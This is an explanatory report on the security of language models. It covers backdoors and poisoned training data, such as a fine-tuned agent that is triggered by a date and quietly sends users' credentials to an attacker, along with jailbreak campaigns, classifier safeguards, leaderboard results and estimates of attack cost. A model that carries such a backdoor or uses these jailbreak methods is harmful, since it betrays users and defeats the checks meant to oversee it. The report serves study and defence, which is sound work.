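Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, since they can recruit employees or break into a company's network. They rate attacks by insiders as moderately likely and pay particular attention to executives, who can often override security controls. They doubt that ordinary criminals would try, because stealing data or demanding a ransom pays better. These judgments are based on motive and opportunity, and there is no record of past attacks to check them against.

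Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside firms, which an attacker might infiltrate to poison the data, although few researchers have studied how practical this is.

The obvious risk for companies that download finished models is a malicious supplier. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that researchers fine-tuned to behave normally until the date in its system prompt reached a chosen year. After that, it still did what the user asked but also sent the user's login credentials to the attacker. A business that tested this agent before the chosen year would have seen nothing wrong.

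Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each saved version of a model and check the signature at every stage, so that nobody can swap in a poisoned copy. Like the hashes for image datasets, a signature proves only that a file is the one the supplier released. It gives little protection if the supplier or one of its employees planted the backdoor.

### The real-world record

As of December 2026, there appears to be no independently confirmed case of an attacker planting a hidden backdoor in a leading model through its training data. Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for signs that anyone had used the attack they devised, and found no malicious changes. The only suspicious domain in one of them belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

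The strongest claim to the contrary concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained on it, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Ruling out an ordinary jailbreak would require access to DeepSeek's training data or a comparison with a model trained without the text. If the account is right, one person without inside access has already poisoned the training data of a released model.

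ExecutiveGov cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda, and reports that popular chatbots have cited the network's sites. But a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page its model never trained on, so the citations alone don't show that anyone poisoned a model. Activists have also published corrupted material to protest against AI companies, according to TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from*. TechRadar expects them to struggle to corrupt the big commercial models, whose makers filter their data, and sees more danger for specialised systems in hospitals and banks, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

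The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no leading model has a backdoor. A successful backdoor would stay hidden until somebody used the trigger, and outsiders can rarely inspect a leading model's training data.

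## Safeguards around the model and the cost of breaking them, from 2025

Safety training relies on the model itself to refuse harmful requests, even though this is the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate. By 2025 attackers had found so many ways around these refusals that the leading developers also began to put separate safeguards around their models. Anthropic deployed a new kind of classifier with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI put several layers of protection around ChatGPT Agent in July, according to FAR.AI's report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

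A second layer helps most when it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose Tarn's kettle assistant answers one in ten forbidden requests, and a classifier that reads its answers misses one bad answer in five. If the two fail independently, 2 per cent of forbidden requests get through. But if every disguise that fools the assistant also fools the classifier, 10 per cent get through, the same as with no classifier.

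### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, are based on a set of written rules called a constitution. The rules list categories of content to block, such as recipes for mustard gas, and neighbouring categories to allow, such as recipes for mustard.

A language model then turns the rules into training data by writing example questions and answers for each category. A program adds variety by translating the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because a classifier trained only on dangerous text might learn to block anything that mentions a chemical. Anthropic trains both the input and output classifiers on this data. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without first collecting real cases of misuse.

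In an automated test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In the first contest, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions.

A grading model decided whether an answer counted by comparing it with a rubric that listed the topics a full answer would cover. The grader had instructions to require a minimum number of topics and to look for technical depth and concrete steps. An incomplete answer could still count if it made significant progress.

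The prototype needed too much computing power and refused too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a second version. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make the protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. About 340 people took part, and four of them got it to answer all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Making the classifiers less intrusive and reducing the computing they need may have made them easier to beat, but more people attacked the second version than the first, so the two contests are not directly comparable.

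### A cheaper second version

In January 2026 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor with three main changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. First, a new "exchange" classifier evaluates the question and answer together. The original output classifier evaluated answers alone, and some answers look harmless without the question. Second, screening happens in two stages. A check that needs little computing runs on all traffic, and one that needs much more runs only on exchanges that look suspicious. Third, the system uses probes, which reuse the model's own activations and so need very little extra computing.

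Most of the reduction in computing comes from screening in stages. In an invented example, the first check uses 1 unit of computing per exchange and the second uses 100. If the first check sends 2 per cent of exchanges to the second, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per exchange, compared with 100 if the second check ran on every exchange. The real system used about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needed on its own.

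The new system also refused only 0.05 per cent of production traffic. For a service receiving a million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 500 needless refusals, compared with the 3,800 added by the first version, which refused an extra 0.38 per cent. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI also tested versions of it.

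### The layers around GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar design for two of the three models it released in July, the most capable, Sol, and the mid-sized Terra. Activation classifiers monitor the model's internal signals while it writes. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it.

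All three models also have a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model compares the flagged answers with a detailed list of threats and blocks those that pose a high risk. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the whole monitor caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biological ones and 80.6 per cent of the cyber ones. These figures don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

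Other safeguards apply to the customer's account. Someone who repeatedly asks for help chaining software exploits may face a review, tighter blocking or a ban, even if no single request was serious enough to block. Verified security researchers and biologists can apply for an account with fewer restrictions. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It admits that they also hinder some legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

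OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on a benchmark of hacking tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the attack did not make the model less able. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0 per cent at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened them against this attack.

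### Attackers who adapt to the defence

That zero applies to one attack that OpenAI had already seen. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how far such results can be trusted by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods tuned to each one. The methods were familiar ones, including gradient search, reinforcement learning and random search. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. People competing for prizes broke every defence they were given.

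The original tests had mostly used attacks that were older than the defences. Those attacks were not designed to get around the defences, so a defence can stop all of them and still fail against an attacker who studies how it works. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same problem with image classifiers in 2017.

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. A low success rate in a static test is good evidence that the defence stops people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but weak evidence that it stops anyone with time and skill, and weaker still once the defence is public. A success rate from an adaptive test is more informative, but only when reported with how long the attackers had and what they knew about the defence.

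### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which makes it hard to compare companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a static test that ran the same attacks on models from four companies. Timm and colleagues collected jailbreaks from papers, code repositories and online forums, and reduced them to 67 techniques: 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 ways of converting the text into a different form, and six follow-up messages written in advance. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

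The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced tester put together another 500 based on intuition about what usually works, without tailoring them to any model. The researchers used the combinations to deliver 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half the requests asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

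Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area and kept it if it succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, and those that passed on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75 per cent) counted as a universal jailbreak for that area. An answer counted as a success if it passed three automated checks, which tested whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and whether it covered enough of a rubric like the one Sharma and colleagues had used.

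| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. On Gemini the figures were 2 and 46 per cent. The expert's combinations mostly exploited the weak points that random search had found, but did so more effectively. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two stronger models, also had no universal jailbreaks.

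Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The outer layers may explain much of this. When the researchers sent the biological requests with no jailbreak, the services rejected at least 80 per cent of them before the model started to answer. Google's and xAI's services rejected none of the cyber requests at that stage, and both companies' models had universal jailbreaks for cyber. Anthropic's service rejected every request in every area. But early rejection can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's service rejected under 3 per cent of the chemical requests at that stage, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for chemistry on Sol.

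The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. A human review of 600 answers found that the automated checks had missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of the failures as jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75 per cent. The checks did not establish whether the answers were accurate.

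### Estimating what an attacker would pay

The $58 for Grok is the total spent on the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one, and many of the 63 could be slight variations on a single idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and discards it if it fails on more than half. He tests the survivors more thoroughly and stops when one proves reliable. His expected cost is:

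cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × R

In this formula, c is the price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a combination passes the first check, V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. The full test takes 103 attempts, the number needed, by a standard statistical calculation, to tell a success rate of 85 per cent from one of 75 per cent. R is 1 if the working combinations are all different, and rises as more of them are near-copies.

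Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and the pool has 1,000 combinations. Five per cent of them pass the first check, and 20 are expected to pass both. Those 20 contain only five separate ideas, so R, the correction for near-copies, is 4. Each combination takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts on average. The attacker goes through 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 combinations, which would cost 50 × 12.75 × $0.02 = $12.75, and multiplying by R raises this to $51. Skipping the first check and giving every combination the full test would cost $412.

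With the real data, the model gives these costs:

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosive | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

These prices are rough. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24 by simply dividing spending by finds, whereas the model gives $206. The attacker in the model also already has FAR.AI's tools, which someone starting from nothing would have to build. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed a good deal but the ranking of the models did not. The leaderboard therefore ranks safeguards much more reliably than it estimates the cost of breaking them.

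### What it means to find none

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the published cost is "over $14,200" in all five areas, which is a statistical lower limit. If a search of n random combinations finds none that work, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of working combinations is below about 3 ÷ n. For 1,000 combinations that is 0.3 per cent, so the random search alone can't rule out that as many as about 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations would work.

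The figure of $14,200 also gives little information about any particular model, and is best read as a rough measure of how hard the researchers searched. It is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok. It also stays the same whether or not the imagined attacker uses the cheap first check, although the formula suggests that the check should save a lot of money when nearly every combination fails.

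Still, if random combinations were as likely to work on Fable 5 as on Gemini, the chance of finding none among 1,000 would be about one in 77 million, treating the combinations as independent. The models therefore do differ in their resistance to this kind of attack, and someone who relies on recycled public techniques would do far better against Grok or Gemini. Such a person can also switch to whichever model the techniques work on. The comparison may be biased, though. FAR.AI had already helped test Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may have had a chance to prepare for similar attacks.

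The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues never used a model's reply to improve the next attempt, and they set even the follow-up messages in advance. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but running them across so many requests would have cost too much. The excluded methods include an automated one that AISI announced in February 2026 and says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

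### The record of the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's own testers do adapt their attacks, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse increased about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, and credits dedicated engineering for the improvement.

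The improvement was also uneven. Davies reports that breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other kinds of harm. This fits the leaderboard, where biology was the only area where all four models resisted the attacks. Developers have put much of their effort into preventing biological weapons misuse, so a model's result there is a poor guide to its safeguards elsewhere.

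Expert time is a useful measure because it can keep rising even if every system eventually fails. But it depends on who the experts are. A team that has spent two years breaking safeguards may get faster with practice, in which case the 40-fold increase understates how much harder the task became. The two models were also chosen to illustrate a trend, and AISI notes that the time is increasing only for certain models and categories of request.

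### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI reports in the system card that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. FAR.AI tested Sol the week after its launch and found nothing in the same area.

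Timing may be part of the explanation. OpenAI had already worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, so FAR.AI tested a model with some of its weaknesses fixed. But timing is unlikely to be the full explanation, because AISI had kept finding new jailbreaks after each set of fixes and told OpenAI that it expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and that model passed FAR.AI's test too.

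The main difference is how much the attackers could learn during testing. FAR.AI sent finished prompts to the public interface and scored the replies. AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the monitor that decided whether to block an answer, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. When an attempt failed, AISI's testers could find out which layer had stopped it and why, and change that part of the attack. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI had let them switch off individual protections to examine the rest separately.

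Real attackers don't have this access, so "within hours" underestimates how long an outsider would need. Outsiders would have to guess why an attempt had failed, and each flagged attempt would bring them closer to a ban. But secrecy is fragile protection, because an employee could leak the policy or an outsider could work out much of it through patient testing.

If a skilled tester charges $200 an hour and needs ten hours, the jailbreak costs $2,000, well below the $14,200 minimum. That minimum is the least someone would expect to spend trying FAR.AI's combinations at random, whereas a skilled tester learns from each failure. A company that wants to know how its safeguards would hold up against a determined opponent has to pay for an adaptive test, and repeat it whenever the safeguards change.

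## Whether more capable models are easier or harder to subvert

Leading models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, and they resist most of the jailbreaks that worked then. Their capability may not be the reason, because the capability of attackers and the effort developers spent on defence also changed over those years.

Suppose Tarn moves its kettle assistant to a newer model, and the success rate of its testers' jailbreaks falls from 30 to 10 per cent. Greater capability may make the new model better at detecting tricks. The model's developer may also have put much more work into safety training, or the testers may have reused old prompts that the developer had already seen. If capability explains the drop, Tarn can expect the next model to be safer still, but if safety training explains it, the improvement will last only as long as the developer keeps up that work.

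### Abilities that give attackers new openings

An attack can fail because the model is too weak to follow it. In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 answered harmful requests written in Base64, while GPT-3.5 mostly produced confused replies. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result from Halawi and colleagues, who fine-tuned models first to use a cipher and then on harmful examples written in it. GPT-4 learned the cipher and consistently gave harmful answers, but GPT-3.5 never learned it. The same reasoning applies to rare languages, since a model can't be misled in a language it doesn't understand, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

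By 2026, attacks that included Base64 and ciphers almost never worked on the Claude models that Franco tested, although those models are much more capable than GPT-4. A plausible explanation is that greater capability made models vulnerable to these attacks and later safety training removed the vulnerability.

Attackers can also exploit a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking, which relies on this ability, needed fewer examples on the larger models in the Claude 2.0 family.

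Larger models also followed injected instructions more often in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which models get worse as they grow. A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. But when *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the contest's tasks, performance on six of them fell with size and then recovered. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the eleven showed a steady decline. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's own paper, also reports that step-by-step reasoning reversed the trend on several tasks. The early results on injection are therefore a poor guide to how today's models behave, particularly since developers now train models to rank instructions by source.

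### Learning faster from poisoned data

Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models pick up bad behaviour more quickly. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2 per cent) were harmful. One set taught models to answer harmful questions, another to be hostile to a politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

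They scored each model from 0 to 1 before and after training and measured learning by the increase in score. Within each model family, larger models learned more from the harmful questions and the political examples after five passes through the training data. The insecure code showed the same tendency, but chance could explain it. For harmful questions, the increase in score was 0.063 larger for each unit of the logarithm of model size. If that is a natural logarithm, a model ten times as large would gain about 0.15 more.

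Some of this gap may come from better answers, because the score for harmful questions depends on how specific and convincing the reply is, as well as on whether the model refuses. If two models complied equally often, the more knowledgeable one would still score higher. Bowen and colleagues suggest two other explanations: larger models learn more from each example, or their safety training is easier to remove.

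In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. This may be because the smallest version was unusually vulnerable, or because of how Google trained the family. Without Gemma 2, the link between size and susceptibility was statistically significant for all three datasets after five passes.

In pretraining, by contrast, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, at every model size tested. Both results are evidence that size does not protect a model from poisoned data.

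### Size alone and size with training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating the effect of model size from the effect of defensive effort. The study used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models are especially useful because they range from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same public text. The researchers turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then attacked them with several methods, including GCG, which uses gradients to search for nonsense suffixes.

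Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

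Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent within five rounds of attacks and retraining. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took so much more computation that they used more in total.

Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attack changed slightly. After training against strings at the end of a text, they resisted strings placed 90% of the way through, while the smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. Capability seems to help a model generalise from its training against attacks, but only to fairly similar attacks.

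The researchers also compared what each side had to spend. For a model of a given size, the relationship is roughly:

A = c · D^s

D is the computing the defender uses for adversarial training, and A is the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time. The number c depends on the model, and s measures how quickly A rises with D. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much computing would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The measured s was below 1 for every model size, so attackers had the advantage. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually overtake attackers if the trend continues.

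Most of these results come from classifiers, where success is easy to define. In one test of chat models, larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks more consistently. Those models had already gone through safety training, so the test cannot show how size affects resistance in models without it.

### More time to reason

A developer can let a reasoning model write more intermediate steps before it answers without retraining it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues used this to test how well OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Because each model's parameters stayed the same, any difference in its resistance had to come from the amount of reasoning.

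In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which an attacker used to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. Longer attacks worked more often, but at any given attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted on a web page.

A little reasoning sometimes made the model easier to attack. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest level of reasoning, probably because the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. As reasoning increased, the attack succeeded more often at first, then less often.

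Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, then tried each one at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
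| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the work needed per successful attack. This is useful, but attacks still succeeded far more often than in the arithmetic tests, where success rates were near zero. The number of attempts hardly differed among the middle three levels.

Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it did little against requests that exploited unclear ones. An attacking model that removed the harmful purpose from a question and asked for related general information succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of these answers did not break OpenAI's policy, so the problem was partly the grader, which counted them as harmful.

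Attackers can also persuade a model to cut its reasoning short. This attack, which the researchers called "think less", worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, as long as attackers can't access the intermediate steps. When attackers could access them, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This matters for agents that call tools while they reason, since some of their intermediate steps may be exposed.

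The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on earlier defensive work. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and reports that extra reasoning added most to models that were already robust, for example through adversarial training. If so, capability and defensive work each increase the other's effect, and there may be no single answer to how much each contributed.

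### The gap between attacker and target

The studies above mostly vary the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied both the attacker and the target. The researchers removed the refusals from 22 open models so that they would act as attackers, and set them against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs. The attackers used PAIR, Crescendo and two other methods that imitate human persuasion. The researchers tested each pair on 50 harmful requests, with up to about 25 tries per request, and kept the result of whichever method did best.

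The study measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Attackers' success rate rose almost linearly with their score. Targets with higher scores were generally harder to break, and success fell quickly once a target outscored the strongest attacker. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering, which makes sense for methods based on persuasion.

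For each target, the researchers fitted a curve that depends on the gap between the two scores:

δ = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−kδ + b))

Here a and t are the attacker's and target's exam scores, as fractions, and ASR is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. The first formula stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98 to 99 per cent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. The number k sets how steep the curve is, and b moves it left or right.

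To forecast how well people will do, Panfilov and colleagues gave a human attacker a score of 89.8 per cent and used the median curve across targets, with k at 1.5 and b at −0.7. Against a model that scores 95 per cent, the gap is ln(0.898 / 0.102) − ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77. The exponent is then 1.5 × 0.77 − 0.7, or about 0.45, and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^0.45), or 39 per cent. The same calculation for other targets gives:

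| Target's exam score | Gap δ | Predicted success for the same human |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 96% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 87% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 67% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 39% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 13% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 5% |

A person whose skill stays the same would therefore become much less effective, but only after models passed human level on the exam. The last rows depend on tiny differences in score, which an exam with a few wrong answers in its key could not measure.

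The forecast has more serious problems. An exam score is a questionable measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking, and the simulated attackers did not learn from their successes as people do. The curve also fits the strongest targets poorly, explaining only 29 per cent of the variation in success for OpenAI's o3 and 31 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 80 per cent for several Qwen2.5 models. The forecast is about models even stronger than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from early 2025. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's testers still found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, although they had inside information and were looking for a few successes rather than measuring an average.

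The prediction also changes if the attacker's model improves. On the same curve, an attacking model that scores 80 per cent would succeed on 54 per cent of requests to a target that scores 85 per cent. If both models improved and the gap between their scores stayed the same, the target would become no safer. An older model left in service would become easier to attack each year as attacking models improved. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing existing products again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

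### How much of the difference comes from defensive effort

The evidence on attackers is the clearest, because Panfilov and colleagues could hold a target fixed and change only the attacking model. Their evidence on targets is weaker because the more capable targets came from different companies and were released later, and their developers may have spent more on safety training. The researchers had no public figures for that spending, so they used the exam score as a proxy for defensive strength.

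Their own data show how much a comparison based on capability alone can miss. Llama 2 70B and Qwen2.5 3B both scored 33 per cent on the exam. For an attacker with the same score, the fitted curves predict success on about 5 per cent of requests to the Llama model and 84 per cent of those to the Qwen model. The system prompt may explain part of this difference, since every target received the one written for Llama 2. The curves also fit the Llama 2 models poorly. Even so, such a large difference between equally capable models is hard to explain without considering their safety training.

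Meta's later models show the same pattern. Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, are the same size and had almost the same exam score, but an equally capable attacker's predicted success rate rises from 14 per cent against the older model to 39 per cent against the newer one. Progress in capability therefore does not automatically bring better protection.

Comparisons among leading models are consistent with this. In the 2025 prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, a model's developer mattered more than its capability. The UK institute credited dedicated engineering, rather than general progress, for the 40-fold rise in the time its experts needed to break biological safeguards.

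To measure the effect of capability in chat models properly, a developer would have to train one family of models in several sizes, give each size several different amounts of the same safety training, and test them all against the same attackers. Howe and colleagues did something close to this with classifiers, and found that size helped mainly when the models had also received defensive training.

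## Whether misuse does more harm as the tools improve

When researchers attacked GPT-2 in 2019, they got racist sentences that anyone could have written without it. An equally successful attack on a model that can break into computer networks could do far more damage. Many researchers and developers therefore expect misuse to become more harmful as models improve, even if attacks succeed no more often than before. The argument runs as follows:

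1. Someone who subverts a model can use its abilities for his own purposes.
2. Those abilities grow from one generation of models to the next.
3. A given rate of successful attack therefore does more harm over time.

The two premises alone don't imply that misuse does more harm as the tools improve. It must also be true that the attacker lacks the abilities himself and can't get them elsewhere, and that his victims gain less than he does from the same progress.

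### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument that misuse does more harm as the tools improve appears in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The paper covers AI in general, including systems that attackers own, so its argument does not depend on anyone tricking a chatbot. Once trained to do a task, a system may do it more cheaply than a person, and with more computing power it can repeat the task many more times. Brundage and colleagues expected that more people would therefore be able to afford an attack, that those who already could would attack more often, and that attackers would find it worthwhile to pursue targets that had not been worth the trouble before.

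Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the reader into giving up money or a password. A message written for one victim works better than a generic one but takes skilled labour. Suppose a fraudster can research and write 20 personal messages a day and one in ten works, which gives him two victims a day. If a model writes 10,000 messages a day that work half as often, he gets 500.

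Brundage and colleagues made these predictions on the condition that nobody developed adequate defences, and they left open whether attackers or defenders would gain in the long run.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) stated in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that people will increasingly use AI systems to cause harm as the systems grow more capable. They also divided misuse into a chain of steps in which an attacker acquires the necessary abilities, uses them, and causes harm, after which society can respond. Some of these abilities have nothing to do with AI. For example, a design for a new toxin is harmless until someone obtains the ingredients and makes it, which is why much of the export control connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals rather than information.

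Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, likewise wrote that rapid advances increase the potential for societal harm as well as the number of useful applications. Their list of 18 unsolved problems has one entry for jailbreaks and prompt injections and another for the malicious use of dual-use abilities. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) connects the two, arguing that jailbreaking becomes more dangerous as models learn more, because each success gives access to more harmful information.

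These works present the claim as a reasonable expectation. Most of the evidence that can test it is more recent.

### Expected harm as a product

The argument is easier to test if harm is written as a product of four numbers:

expected harm = N × b × s × D

N is the number of attempts, b is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, s is the chance that the attacker then completes the task, and D is the damage if the attacker does. The attack success rates that most researchers report measure only b. Improvements in the models' abilities mainly raise s, though they can also raise N by attracting more attackers and D by making larger targets possible.

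In a hypothetical example, a new model is fifty times as hard to jailbreak as the old one but, once jailbroken, is fifty times as likely to complete the attacker's task.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards (b) | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that the task then succeeds (s) | 1% | 50% |
| Damage per success (D) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
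| Expected harm | $500,000 | $500,000 |

A developer could truthfully announce that the success rate of jailbreaks had fallen from 50 to 1 per cent, but the expected harm would be the same if each success did 50 times as much harm. If the new model also attracted twice as many attackers, the expected harm would double.

Better model abilities cannot keep increasing the harm from a single task indefinitely. If attackers who get past a model's safeguards succeed at the task 50 per cent of the time, better abilities can at most double that rate, while the chance of getting past the safeguards can keep falling. Once the success rate reaches 100 per cent, better abilities add harm only if they attract more attackers or let them attempt more damaging tasks.

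The product also includes harm that the attacker could have done without the model. If his chance of success with other tools is s₀, the harm that the model adds is:

added harm = N × b × (s − s₀) × D

A model that raises a criminal's chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent adds a fifth as much harm as one that raises it from zero to 50 per cent, even though the attacks look equally successful. Most objections to the argument amount to saying that the chance of success with the model is lower than it looks, that the chance without it is higher than it looks, or that defenders will reduce both.

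### How much ability survives a jailbreak

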